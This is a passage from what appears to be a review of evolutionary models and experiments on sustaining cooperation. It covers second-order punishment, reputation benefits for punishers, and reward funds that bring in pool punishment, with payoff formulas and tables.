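Fining requires less spending than rewarding because people who always reward helpers are never fined, so once everyone rewards helpers, nobody has to spend anything on fining. Second-level rewards, by contrast, cost $\delta^2$ in every game.

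Providers still cannot spread when they are rare, even though the arrangement is stable once they are common. In PR+RR with $\delta = 1/2$ and $\mu = 6$, they must make up more than 21 percent of the population when everyone else is a free rider, or more than 40 percent when everyone else is a second-order free rider. A lone provider among free riders loses 1.5, as in PR. All 24 versions have this problem, because a lone provider always loses by helping and never meets another provider who could make up the loss.

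Removing the reward for punishers also makes little difference. The condition for stability stays the same, and the tipping point against free riders rises only from 21 to 24 percent. Removing the fines for free riders as well raises it to 34 percent, and universal cooperation is still stable. When nobody is free riding, people in PR+RR remain ready to punish because they also reward helpers and earn rewards for doing so. If punishing were a separate trait, those rewards would not protect it from drift.

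### The assumption that holds the solution together

An incentive-provider in PR+RR helps, fines free riders, and rewards helpers, punishers and people who reward helpers. Okada and colleagues describe the critical assumption as a link between the two levels of incentives, where anyone who gives incentives for helping or refusing to help also gives incentives for how others respond to those choices. This link excludes the third-order free riders mentioned earlier, so the model needs no third level of incentives.

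Without the link, the damage these people would do depends on the version. In PR, someone who punishes but never rewards other punishers saves little once free riders are rare, as in the earlier example. If 90 percent of the population punish and 1 percent are free riders, the saving is about 0.002 per game with $\delta = 1/2$. Rewards for punishers would therefore fade slowly, leaving ordinary peer punishment.

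In PR+RR, the same omission saves 0.25 in every game when everyone cooperates, because someone always rewards a helper and so there is always a rewarder to reward. Third-order free riders would therefore spread quickly. As they did, rewarding helpers would no longer be advantageous, and the population would follow the same path to free riding as in PR+R. PR+RR thus holds up best within the model but is the more fragile of the two arrangements when people can separate the levels.

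Replacing the second-level rewards with fines would slow this process, since nobody has to pay to fine others while everyone rewards helpers. But third-order free riders could still spread by drift. Sasaki and colleagues note in their 2014 paper that this problem recurs at each higher level of peer punishment.

Okada and colleagues defend the link between giving incentives at one level and giving them at the next partly by comparing it with an alternative assumption, that everyone who cooperates also gives incentives to others. The alternative would remove second-order free riders, so no second level of incentives would be needed. They regard the evidence for it as unsettled, citing one experiment that found a correlation between cooperation and punishment and another that found none. They find their own link more plausible because it connects two behaviours of the same kind, whereas helping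 someone and sanctioning someone are different kinds of behaviour.

This argument is reasonable for someone who rewards helpers and also rewards others who do the same. It is weaker for PR+RR as a whole, which combines fines and rewards. Okada and colleagues cite an analysis of German survey data that found no relationship between rewarding and punishing. They use it as evidence against the link between cooperating and giving incentives, but it also casts doubt on a strategy that always rewards and punishes.

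Studies also disagree about whether a meta-norm needs the two kinds of punishment to be linked. Galan and Izquierdo thought Axelrod's norm would be unlikely to last without the link, but *The evolution of metanorms*, a later replication of Axelrod's simulation, did not support the idea that the link is necessary. A norm that can emerge without the link could still decay later, as the linked version did in much longer runs.

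Okada and colleagues rely on experiments by Kiyonari and Barclay for direct evidence, but these support the link only for rewards. Participants in *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008) backed people who rewarded cooperators but did not reward people who punished free riders.

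## Punishers are repaid through their reputation

Punishers may not need deliberate rewards if people who know what they did treat them better afterwards. Barclay points out in *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment* (2006) that rewarding a punisher is a sacrifice that itself needs explaining. Trusting or fearing a punisher, however, can be in an observer's own interest.

Reputation could work in three ways. People can refuse to help free riders and save themselves the cost of helping. They can cooperate with known punishers to avoid a fine. Or they can prefer punishers as partners, because punishing suggests that a person is trustworthy.

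### Refusing to help free riders

*Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models a group whose members first decide whether to contribute to a public good, at a net cost of $C$, and then spend many periods helping one another. In each period, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the other $n-1$ members can give that person a benefit of $b$ at a cost of $c$. Another period follows with probability $w$, so the helping lasts $1/(1-w)$ periods on average.

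Everyone starts in good standing. A person who fails to contribute loses their standing for life, while one who fails to help someone in good standing loses it only until they next help. Defectors neither contribute nor help. Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone, and Shunners contribute but try to help only people in good standing. Cooperators and Shunners fail to help with probability $e$, for instance because they are ill.

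Shunners punish by withholding help, so they are $c$ better off than if they had helped. Refusing doesn't harm their own standing, because the person they refuse is in bad standing. Even when everyone contributes, mistakes keep putting people in bad standing for a while. Cooperators give up $c$ to help them and Shunners do not, so Shunners earn slightly more and second-order free riders cannot spread. Under ordinary peer punishment, mistakes instead leave punishers earning less than second-order free riders.

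Defectors cannot invade a population of Shunners if

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e}{1-w}\,(b-c)(1-we) > C.$$

The left side is what a contributor expects to gain from mutual aid. With 100 members, $b=2$, $c=1$, $e=0.05$ and an average of 20 periods, it is about 17.9, so contributing at a cost of 5 is easily worthwhile. With an average of five periods, contributing would not be worthwhile, so the threat works only if people keep needing each other's help for long enough. The condition does not include the size of the public benefit, so, as Panchanathan and Boyd note, the same threat could sustain a costly custom that leaves the group worse off.

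In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objects that the model leaves out people who contribute to the public good but then refuse to help anyone. In his simplified version, cooperation breaks down when they appear. But under the original rules, they would lose their standing the first time they refused. With the numbers above, they would lose 5 by contributing and receive only about 1.9 in aid. The objection is probably strongest where people cannot reliably tell who has refused to help, or whether the refusal was justified. Panchanathan and Boyd assume that everyone knows everyone's history, and they did not analyse what happens when people disagree about it.

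Their model is also bistable, so a few Shunners among Defectors die out if groups form at random. Shunners can spread if they are slightly more likely to interact with each other and mutual aid lasts long enough. But Panchanathan and Boyd think that mutual aid probably came first, among people who paid no attention to public goods. In that population, a rare Shunner refuses to help neighbours who have not contributed. The neighbours consider the refusal unjustified and stop helping the Shunner. The longer mutual aid lasts, the more the Shunner loses, and only a very strong tendency for Shunners to interact with each other makes up for the loss. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that random fluctuations, or groups copying more successful groups, could bring about the shift to shunning.

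### Known punishers deter free riding

Punishers have to earn back what they spend on imposing fines. *The evolution of punishment through reputation* (Dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind, 2011) showed mathematically that they can if a reputation for punishing makes others more likely to help them.

In the five-player game, expecting even one fine is enough to make contributing worthwhile. Suppose that a punisher plays with four people who contribute only if they recognise a punisher in the group. If they do not recognise this one, the punisher ends with −1.6, as before. If they do, all five contribute, and the punisher earns 2 without fining anyone. One such game more than repays the cost of earning the reputation. The other four also earn 2, but the punisher keeps the reputation in the next group, while they may join one where nobody contributes.

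This reputation brings punishers no benefit among people who always defect, so the mechanism depends on people who respond to it. Dos Santos and Wedekind (2015), in *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation*, let that response evolve. They simulated 500 individuals who played a public goods game and could then fine defectors. Each individual's strategy determined whether it punished and how many members of its group needed a given reputation before it would contribute. Every run began with defectors who never punished.

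Individuals who contributed only when a known punisher was present spread first. While there were no punishers, they behaved exactly like defectors, so they seem to have spread by drift. Once they were common, a few punishers could prosper and establish cooperation. The pattern also held in populations of up to 10,000, divided into groups of 100 to reduce the effect of drift. Cooperation could still collapse when punishers who contributed unconditionally took over, because non-punishers could then replace them, and defectors could replace the non-punishers.

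A reputation for generosity worked much less well than one for punishing, because recognising a contributor gives a self-interested player no reason to contribute. A reputation for rewarding contributors often got cooperation started, but players who did not reward then took over. Punishment reputations also still worked when players forgot more, because recognising one punisher can be enough to make a player contribute.

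In *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation*, Dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind (2013) tested deterrence with 163 students in groups of seven to nine. A donor could pay 1 Swiss franc to give a receiver 2, and the receiver could then pay 1 to take 2 from the donor. A screen showed each receiver's record of punishing donors who refused to give but kept donors anonymous, so nobody could gain a reputation for generosity.

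One extra donation covered the cost of imposing two fines. On average, the extra help punishers received fully covered what they had spent on fines. But across the 11 groups that played all 16 rounds under the same rules, the correlation between members' punishment records and their net gains varied widely, from −0.80 to 0.78. Punishers did best in groups where donors distinguished most sharply between them and other receivers.

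In four other groups, the experimenters removed the option to punish after eight rounds but kept the records on display. Donors then stopped favouring people who had punished. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that donors had favoured punishers out of fear, not to reward a public service.

### Punishing as a sign of trustworthiness

Punishers might also benefit from people who have nothing to fear from them. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, model a Chooser who decides whether to accept a Signaller as a partner. Trustworthy Signallers do best by cooperating when trusted, while exploitative ones do best by cheating. The Chooser cannot see a Signaller's type, but can see whether the Signaller punished someone for treating a third person selfishly.

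Suppose that acceptance is worth $V$ to a Signaller, and that punishing has a net cost of $k_T$ for trustworthy people and $k_E$ for exploitative people. Only trustworthy people punish if

$$k_T < V < k_E.$$

Jordan and colleagues allow the two types to overlap. In their model, either type may give up little or much by punishing, relative to $V$, but trustworthy people are more likely to give up little. Choosers do best by accepting only punishers if, on average, they gain from accepting people who give up little by punishing and lose from accepting the rest.

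For example, suppose a third of Signallers are trustworthy, and 40 percent of them can punish at little loss to themselves, compared with only 10 percent of exploitative Signallers. Two thirds of punishers are then trustworthy, compared with a quarter of non-punishers. If the Chooser gains 1 from a good partner and loses 1 from a bad one, the Chooser gains a third on average by accepting a punisher and loses a half by accepting a non-punisher. These values fit one of the cases that Jordan and colleagues simulated, in which this use of punishment evolved.

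The argument requires a reason why trustworthy people would lose less by punishing. Jordan and colleagues suggest that whatever makes honesty worthwhile, such as lasting relationships or leaders who reward cooperation, also makes it worthwhile to prevent harm to others. For instance, a victim may return the favour. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who may protect them from retaliation.

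Helping is usually a clearer sign of trustworthiness than punishing, so Jordan and colleagues predicted that punishment would lose much of its value as a signal when people could also help. They tested this online with about 400 pairs in each of three conditions. Depending on the condition, the Signaller could first share money with a stranger, pay to punish someone who had refused to share, or do both in separate games. A Chooser who knew what the Signaller had done then decided how much money to send them. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

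| | Punishing, with no chance to help | Punishing, with a chance to help | Helping, with no chance to punish | Helping, with a chance to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who did it | 41% | 30% | 81% | 82% |
| Extra share of money that Choosers sent them | 16 points | 4 points | 39 points | 37 points |
| Extra share that they returned | 8 points | −0.3 points | 25 points | 22 points |

The second and third rows show the differences, in percentage points, between people who punished or helped and people who did not. When punishing was the only option, punishers were trusted more than non-punishers and were more trustworthy. When people could also help, punishers were trusted only slightly more and were no more trustworthy. The chance to punish made little difference to the value of helping.

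Fear cannot easily explain these results, because Signallers could not retaliate against a Chooser who sent little. In a further experiment, Jordan and colleagues compared this game with one in which Signallers could reject a low offer at a cost to themselves. A reputation for retaliating should matter more in the second game, but the advantage of having punished was 3 points there, compared with 16 in the original game.

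### Do people punish to attract partners?

Punishment can attract partners even when people don't punish for that purpose. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, tested this with 902 people who saw a stranger divide money unfairly. Some could pay to punish the stranger, and others could pay to help the victim. In one treatment, nobody would learn their choice. In another, a future partner would learn it, and in a third, that partner would also choose between two participants.

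People spent more when a future partner would know what they had done. The estimated increase was 5 cents when the partner only observed them and 8 cents when the partner could also choose whom to partner with, but the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. Competition to be chosen had no clear effect on helping either. Earlier experiments had found such an effect, so the weak result here may reflect the design. In those experiments the chosen partner received new money straight away, whereas here they might receive nothing.

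Punishers had an advantage when partners chose between candidates. If two candidates had spent different amounts on punishment, partners picked the bigger spender 36 times out of 56, compared with 63 times out of 65 when the candidates had spent different amounts on helping. People who spent more on punishing also returned more money, but spending nothing on punishment was a much weaker sign of untrustworthiness than spending nothing on help.

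People also punish when nobody is watching, which seems to count against explanations based on reputation. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, propose that people habitually act as though others will find out. In four anonymous experiments with 6,076 participants, people punished more when they had no chance to share money, the same pattern found when a future partner could see their choices. This pattern fits the proposal, but the experiments could not show how the habit arose.

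### Reputation can sustain rewards too

Reputation might also solve the problem of peers who refuse to give rewards. In *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, Pal and Hilbe study a donor who can give a recipient $b$ at a cost of $c$. The recipient can then pay $\gamma$ to give the donor a reward worth more than $c$. With probability $\lambda$, the donor knows in advance how the recipient treats donors.

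Suppose that donors help strangers but refuse anyone they know does not reward help. A recipient who never rewards saves $\gamma$ but loses $b$ whenever the donor knows about it. Rewarding therefore pays if

$$\lambda > \frac{\gamma}{b}.$$

If receiving help adds 4 to a player's payoff and giving a reward subtracts 1, helping and rewarding last only when donors know a recipient's habits more than a quarter of the time. Simulated populations quickly learned to do both above that level and stopped doing both below it.

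Second-order free riders become a problem again in larger groups. In the five-player game, rewards from the other four members must together cover the 0.4 that contributing costs, so each must be worth at least 0.1. If each is worth between 0.1 and about 0.13, all four are needed. Above that, three are enough, so one person can stop rewarding without discouraging anyone from contributing. Pal and Hilbe find that with these larger rewards, rewarders and second-order free riders can coexist if people try new strategies fairly often, but that second-order free riders undermine cooperation if people rarely try new strategies.

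Pal and Hilbe also let recipients reward donors who refuse to help. When rewards are costly, rewarding refusal is never profitable in a population that mixes at random, because the giver spends money encouraging people to refuse. It can spread if reputations are almost absent and people tend to meet others with the same strategy, since defectors then collect rewards from each other. It can also survive when giving a reward benefits the giver. Better information about how people reward makes both outcomes rare.

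All these rewards go to people who help or contribute, not to punishers. The same reasoning could apply to punishers if people were more willing to punish on behalf of someone known to reward punishers, but Pal and Hilbe did not model this.

### Whether observers respond

Punishers may gain through reputation, but only if observers see the punishment, consider it fair and have a reason to act on what they saw. Some models explain why observers would act on it, and others don't. *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency* (Ozaki and Ihara, 2025) compares both kinds. In its first model, anyone who punishes a refusal to help a person in good standing automatically gains a good reputation, and others help people with good reputations. In one example, people who help but never punish must make up about 89 percent of the population to outcompete defectors, while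 people who also punish need to make up only about 48 percent.

Their second model lets individuals differ in whether they value punishment. In simulated populations of 100, a preference for punishers could evolve alongside punishment, and cooperation became much more common. This is probably because punishers also tended to be more helpful, so individuals who favoured them were helping other helpers. But punishment did not make established cooperation last longer, and may have hastened its collapse by making mistakes more damaging.

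| Model | Observers' response | Basis for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Panchanathan and Boyd | Refuse to help free riders | Pays once common, but cannot easily spread among people who ignore contributions |
| Dos Santos and Wedekind | Contribute if they recognise a punisher | Evolves in the simulations |
| Jordan and colleagues | Accept punishers as partners | Pays if punishing tends to cost trustworthy people less |
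| Pal and Hilbe | Help people who reward help | Evolves if donors often know who rewards |
| Ozaki and Ihara, first model | Help punishers | Assumed |
| Ozaki and Ihara, second model | Help punishers | Evolves in the simulations |

In most of these models, observers get their information without giving up any of their payoff. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* suggests that deterrence could evolve even if observers have to give up some payoff to learn about recent punishments. A harder problem is that when nobody free rides, newcomers cannot show that they would punish free riders.

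Whether punishers gain trust also depends on how observers interpret the punishment. In Barclay's experiments, participants played a public goods game in groups of four and then chose how much money to entrust to each of the others. After five rounds with a persistent free rider, they placed more trust in a player who had punished the free rider than in an equally generous player who had not. After a single round they made no such distinction, perhaps because one low contribution could have been a mistake. In groups without computer-controlled players, people who fined the lowest contributors gained trust, while those who punished without this justification lost it. Unjustified punishments, including antisocial ones aimed at generous contributors, made up 49 of the 113 cases.

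Observers may view punishers less favorably than this suggests. *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* reports negative evaluations regardless of the free riders' motives. According to *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, helpers gain extra trust when they act without considering personal costs, but punishers do not.

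Punishers can improve their reputation by deciding carefully whom to punish. Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, asked Americans to judge people who had or had not signed petitions against alleged wrongdoers. Judges who could share money with these people gave signers about 15 or 16 percentage points more than non-signers. But signers who had spent little time on opposing views received less than other signers, about 4 points less among Democrats and 2 among Republicans. People were also more likely to sign when others could see whether they had.

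Profit can further weaken the message that punishment sends. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports experiments in which people cooperated less when punishers made money from punishing, even before anyone had punished them. Only a rule restricting punishment to unfair offers prevented the decline.

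## A common reward fund can bring punishers in

A reward fund pays people under a fixed rule, so nobody has to notice each punisher and decide how to treat them. In their 2015 model, Sasaki and colleagues show that such a fund can start with a few people who pay into it voluntarily, and that it brings in punishers if those who pay for punishment get a larger share.

These are pool punishers, who pay the same amount into a punishment fund however many free riders there are. Sasaki and colleagues offer this arrangement as an alternative to the meta-norm that Kendal and colleagues modelled, in which peers reward peer punishers. The Sasaki model can therefore explain how a group might come to pay for something like a police force, but not how it might come to reward individuals who confront free riders.

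### How a reward fund starts

Sasaki and Unemi (2011), in *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds*, studied a reward fund without any punishment. In their model, everyone has to play, the population is infinitely large, and there are three strategies. Rewarders contribute to the public good and to the fund, cooperators contribute only to the public good, and defectors contribute to neither. Only players who contributed to the public good share the fund.

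An example with the numbers Sasaki and colleagues chose in 2015 shows how this can begin. Groups have five members, and a contribution of 1 to the public good triples, as in the game at the start. A rewarder also pays 1 into the fund, and an outside source doubles that payment. A lone rewarder among four defectors pays 2 in total, gets 0.6 back from the public good and takes the whole fund of 2, for a net gain of 0.6.

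The four defectors in that group also earn 0.6 each, because they share the public good. But nearly all other defectors are in groups without a rewarder and earn 0. Rewarders therefore earn more than the population average and can invade when rare. In general, they can do so if

$$c_1\left(1-\frac{r_1}{n}\right) < c_2(r_2-1).$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the contributions to the public good and the reward fund, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their multipliers, and $n$ is the group size. The left side, 0.4 in this example, is what a person loses by contributing to the public good. The right side, 1 in this example, is the outside money that one payment into the fund attracts. With these contributions, the condition holds whenever $r_2$ is above 1.4.

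But rewarders do not stay common. If everyone is a rewarder, everyone earns 3. Someone who stops paying into the fund saves 1 and loses only the 0.4 they would have got back, so they earn 3.6. Cooperators therefore replace rewarders, and the fund empties. Defectors then replace cooperators, as they do in the basic game. Once defectors are common, rewarders can invade again. Sasaki and Unemi find that the three strategies replace each other in an endless cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

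Rewarders can gain on cooperators, even though a cooperator earns exactly 1 more in any group that contains both, because a rewarder's own payment improves the group they are in. A rewarder's payment of 1 returns 2 to them if they are the only contributor to the public good, 1 if there is one other contributor, and only 0.67 if there are two others. Rewarders therefore do better on average when contributors are scarce, and with these numbers they gain on cooperators whenever defectors make up more than about 64 percent of the population. Sasaki and colleagues describe a similar reversal in a version with optional participation as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group is reversed in the population as a whole.

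The cycle can also end in lasting cooperation, depending on the public good. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, combined a reward fund with a good that is provided in full only if enough people contribute. Suppose each member of a group of five can contribute 0.1, and everyone receives a benefit of 1 if all five contribute but only 0.5 otherwise. Universal cooperation is then stable, because a defector would save 0.1 but lose 0.5. Universal defection is also stable, because a lone contributor gives up 0.1 without raising the benefit.

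A reward fund moves the population from one to the other. In their example, a payment of 0.1 into the fund grows to 0.25, so a lone rewarder gains 0.15 from the fund, which more than covers the 0.1 spent on the public good. Rewarders replace defectors, and cooperators then replace rewarders because they don't pay into the fund. This time defectors cannot return. Second-order free riding ends the fund only after rewarders have replaced the defectors. Sasaki and Uchida regard this as a striking contrast with earlier models, where second-order free riders were something to suppress.

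In an ordinary public goods game, a player does better by defecting even when everyone else cooperates, so the group still needs a way to keep defectors out after the reward fund is gone. In the 2015 model, pool punishment keeps them out.

### Five strategies and two funds

Sasaki and colleagues add punishers and non-participants to the three strategies. The game draws groups of $n$ people at random from an infinitely large population. Each person first decides whether to take part. Participants can then pay into the reward fund, next into the punishment fund, and finally into the public good. Rewards and fines depend on who paid into which.

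| Strategy | Pays to the public good | Pays to the reward fund | Pays to the punishment fund | Shares of the reward fund | Fine per punisher in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Rewarder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Punisher | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Non-participant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A non-participant earns a safe income of 1 outside the game. If only one person in a group wants to take part, no game takes place and that person also earns 1.

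The double share for punishers is the second-order reward in this model. It comes from the same fund that pays everyone else who contributed to the public good. Rewarders do not pay for punishment either, but they are not fined. Sasaki and colleagues could have given them a bonus for supporting the reward fund and a fine for not supporting the punishment fund, but for simplicity they assume that the two would cancel out.

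Let $n_C$, $n_R$, $n_P$ and $n_N$ be the numbers of cooperators, rewarders, punishers and non-participants among a person's $n-1$ co-players, and let $m = n_C+n_R+n_P$ be the number of co-players who contribute to the public good. The payoffs are then

$$\begin{aligned}
f_D &= \frac{r_1c_1m}{n-n_N} - r_3c_3n_P\\[4pt]
f_C &= \frac{r_1c_1(m+1)}{n-n_N} - c_1 + \frac{r_2c_2n_R}{n_C+1+n_R+k_{RP}n_P} - k_{PC}r_3c_3n_P\\[4pt]
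f_R &= \frac{r_1c_1(m+1)}{n-n_N} - c_1 + \frac{r_2c_2(n_R+1)}{n_C+n_R+1+k_{RP}n_P} - c_2\\[4pt]
f_P &= \frac{r_1c_1(m+1)}{n-n_N} - c_1 + \frac{k_{RP}r_2c_2n_R}{n_C+n_R+k_{RP}(n_P+1)} - c_3\\[4pt]
f_N &= g.
\end{aligned}$$

In each of the top four lines, the first fraction is a person's share of the public good, and the second, if there is one, is their share of the reward fund. A punisher pays $c_3$ into the punishment fund, and this payment takes $r_3c_3$ from each person the fund fines. The weight $k_{RP}$ is the number of shares a punisher gets for each one a cooperator gets. The weight $k_{PC}$ compares a cooperator's fine with a defector's, so $k_{PC}=1$ means the fines are equal.

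The main example uses the same group size, contributions and multipliers for the public good and the reward fund as before. Each punisher pays $c_3=0.1$, and multiplying this by $r_3=1.6$ gives a fine of 0.16. A punisher gets two shares of the reward fund ($k_{RP}=2$), cooperators and defectors face equal fines ($k_{PC}=1$), and the safe income $g$ is 1. The formulas give the following payoffs for the fifth member of a group when everyone takes part.

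| The other four members | Fifth member defects | Cooperates | Rewards | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 defectors | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 rewarders, 2 defectors | 1.2 | 2.13 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 rewarders | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3 | 4.57 |
| 4 cooperators | 2.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 punishers | 1.76 | 1.36 | 1.22 | 1.9 |

### How rare punishers take over

A lone punisher among defectors ends with −0.5, so punishment cannot spread from there. For a player grouped with two rewarders and two defectors, however, punishing is the best choice. The reward fund holds 4, and a punisher gets two of its four shares, or 2, whereas a cooperator would get 1.33. The extra 0.67 exceeds the 0.1 spent on punishment.

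Much of this comes out of the rewarders' payoffs. Each of the two rewarders earns 0.8 if the fifth member is a punisher and 1.13 if it is a cooperator. They cannot change this, because the fund's rule sets the size of each share.

Punishers can invade the cycle of defectors, rewarders and cooperators if they earn more than the population average over a full cycle. Each of the three common strategies ends the cycle at the share it started with, so it earns exactly that average. Rare punishers therefore increase if they earn more than cooperators over the cycle. Without a reward fund, a rare punisher always earns 0.1 less than a cooperator would in the same group. With the fund, the first punisher in a group earns more than a cooperator would whenever the group includes at least one rewarder.

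At the centre of the cycle, about 64 percent of the population are defectors, 21 percent are cooperators and 14 percent are rewarders, and all three earn the same. A rare punisher earns about 0.08 more than the others, but would earn 0.1 less than them with only one share of the fund. Punishers break even at about 1.5 shares each, so they need a bonus, but it can be smaller than in the main example.

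In a simulation with compulsory participation, Sasaki and colleagues started with 40 percent cooperators, 30 percent rewarders, about 30 percent defectors and only 0.01 percent punishers. The population first went round the cycle while punishers slowly increased. As punishers became common, their fines eliminated the cooperators, and punishers eventually replaced the remaining defectors and rewarders completely. Rewarders could also have started out rare, since the condition for a lone rewarder to spread holds.

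The fund works because it makes universal defection unstable. In a population of only defectors and punishers, punishers spread only if they start above about 78 percent, and below that everyone ends up defecting. When rewarders are available, they replace defectors, and punishers then replace rewarders. The population can therefore reach universal punishment without punishers having to outcompete a majority of defectors.

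When participation is optional, people can also escape universal defection by not taking part. A non-participant earns 1 while defectors earn 0, so most people opt out. The groups that still form are small, which makes contributing worthwhile again. Cooperators return, defectors follow them, and the cycle repeats.

Rewarders can enter this cycle too, if the outside source multiplies the fund enough. Among four defectors, a rewarder earns 0.6, which is less than the safe income of 1. But when most people stay out, a rewarder might face only one defector and earn 1.5. In the simulation, rewarders and punishers each started at 0.01 percent of the population. Rewarders first replaced the non-participants and grew to almost the whole population, and then punishers replaced the rewarders.

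Optional participation did not bring punishers in without the reward fund. In one pair of simulations, punishers took over when they started at 25.98 percent of the population but died out when they started at 25.97 percent.

### Why the reward fund disappears

Punishers do not pay into the reward fund, so the fund shrinks as they replace rewarders, and anyone who still pays in gets little back. In a group of four punishers and one rewarder, the rewarder's payment of 1 grows to 2, but the punishers hold eight of the nine shares. The rewarder receives 0.22 and ends with 1.22, compared with 1.9 for a punisher.

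By then punishers no longer need the bonus, because anyone who does something else earns less. Sasaki and colleagues give three conditions for universal punishment to be stable, one for each type of newcomer. The last column shows what a newcomer earns when punishers earn 1.9.

| Newcomer | Cannot invade if | With the numbers above | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | $k_{PC}r_3 > \frac{1}{n-1}$ | 1.6 > 0.25 | 1.36 |
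| Defector | $c_1\left(1-\frac{r_1}{n}\right) < c_3[(n-1)r_3-1]$ | 0.4 < 0.54 | 1.76 |
| Non-participant | $g < c_1(r_1-1)-c_3$ | 1 < 1.9 | 1 |

The first condition concerns second-order free riders. Cooperators save the 0.1 that punishers pay, but the fund fines them 0.64, even if nobody defects. Selection therefore removes cooperators as soon as they appear, so they cannot spread by drift as they could in the peer models. The fine could be much smaller, because a cooperator's fine only has to be about 16 percent of a defector's to make paying for punishment worthwhile.

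The condition that keeps defectors out is met by the smallest margin. Each 0.1 paid into the punishment fund takes 0.16 from a free rider, and defectors could invade if it took less than 0.125. The deterrent also depends on nearly everyone paying. If one of the other four members is a cooperator, defecting earns 1.92, slightly more than the 1.9 from punishing. This is not a serious danger while cooperators are rare, because few groups contain one, and the fines keep cooperators rare.

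The outside source pays only during the transition. Sasaki and colleagues compare this with subsidies for products such as green cars, where the law often sets conditions for ending the subsidy. Sasaki and Unemi had also described how to make their original fund last by adding a second-order sanction that leads everyone to become a rewarder. But with a fund that doubles each payment, the outside source would have to add 1 per person in every game, indefinitely. Members would earn 3 each, including 1 of outside money. Members of the population of punishers earn 1.9 each without any subsidy.

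### What happens without second-order fines

If the fund fines defectors but not cooperators, a population of punishers is not stable. Even when nobody defects, a cooperator among four punishers earns 2 and a punisher earns 1.9, so cooperators spread until there are too few punishers to deter defectors.

The reward fund can bring punishers back, but only temporarily. Sasaki and colleagues find that when participation is compulsory, the population cycles from defectors to rewarders, then to punishers, then to cooperators, and back to defectors. When participation is optional, the cycle also includes non-participants, and almost everyone stays out of the game for long periods. Without the reward fund, the population returns to universal defection if participation is compulsory, and to a cycle of cooperators, defectors and non-participants if it is optional.

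So the bonus for punishers explains how they become common and the second-order fines explain how they stay common. Neither is enough alone.

Sasaki and colleagues also checked whether the main result depended on the values they chose. They varied the group size, multipliers, costs, punishers' weight and starting shares, with punishers starting at only 0.001 percent of the population in some runs. They also tried a version in which the punishment fund imposes constant fees. The reward fund still led to pool punishment, although the weight punishers needed varied with the other values.

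Rewarding can just about start even in a large group. In a group of 100, contributing 1 to a public good that triples contributions leaves a person 0.97 worse off, compared with 0.4 in a group of five, but the outside source still adds 1 for a lone rewarder.

Another variation changed how much each extra contribution adds to the public good. If each adds less than the one before, the cycle of defectors, rewarders and cooperators can settle into a steady mixture. If each adds more, the swings get larger. Punishers could take over in both cases, as long as their weight in the reward fund was high enough. But if returns diminish strongly enough, universal cooperation can be stable without punishment.

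### Where the money comes from

Rewarding can start only if an outside source adds enough money to the fund. A lone rewarder among defectors loses 0.4 by contributing to the public good, and the source has to make up at least that much. If it added nothing, the rewarder would get back exactly what they had paid into the fund and would still be 0.4 worse off. The source could match a smaller share of the rewarder's payment if the payment were larger, but the total subsidy would have to be the same. If the source added only 10 percent, for example, the first rewarder would have to put more than 4 into the fund.

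The model does not explain why anyone outside the group would provide this money. Outside funding may be a reasonable assumption when a government or charity wants to support a local project, but it is harder to see who would have provided the money before such institutions existed.

A compulsory tax is one alternative. *Mercenary punishment in structured populations* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2021) examines a model in which every member pays a tax to punishers, who watch for defectors and fine them but do not contribute to the public good. The paper cites an earlier result that in large, randomly mixed populations, cooperators and punishers can coexist under the tax, whereas everyone ends up defecting without it.

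The tax can help the first punisher a lot, because defectors pay it too. If each member of a group of five pays a tax of 0.2, a lone punisher collects 1. Punishing is then worthwhile even among defectors, as long as it costs less than 1. No outside money is necessary, but the punisher must already be able to make free riders pay, which Lee and colleagues simply assume.

Tax money may also attract people who do not contribute. When Lee and colleagues had players interact only with their neighbours on a grid, punishers sometimes coexisted with defectors at low fines, after cooperators had died out. In a later model, from *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023), punishers can either contribute to the public good or defect. Those who contributed mostly prevailed when the tax was higher than the cost of punishing. But suppose the tax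 is 0.3, punishing costs 1 and the public good triples. The first punisher in a population of defectors then earns 0.1 more than the others by contributing and 0.5 more by defecting, so the tax gives punishers who free ride a stronger start.

### Who shares in the reward fund

A rewarder must also be able to benefit from their own gift. In the main example, the first rewarder receives the whole fund because nobody else in the group contributed to the public good. If the fund went only to other people, the first rewarder would get nothing from it and end with −1.4. The first rewarders can spread without help from chance, relatives or reputation because they use the fund to collect a subsidy for contributing, rather than making a sacrifice for others.

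The fund must also keep defectors out. dos Santos (2015), in *The evolution of anti-social rewarding and its countermeasures in public goods games*, considers defectors who set up their own fund and reward each other. If they can obtain the same outside match and benefit from their own gifts, a defector gains as much from a fund as a rewarder does but avoids the 0.4 loss from contributing to the public good, so the reward gives nobody a reason to contribute.

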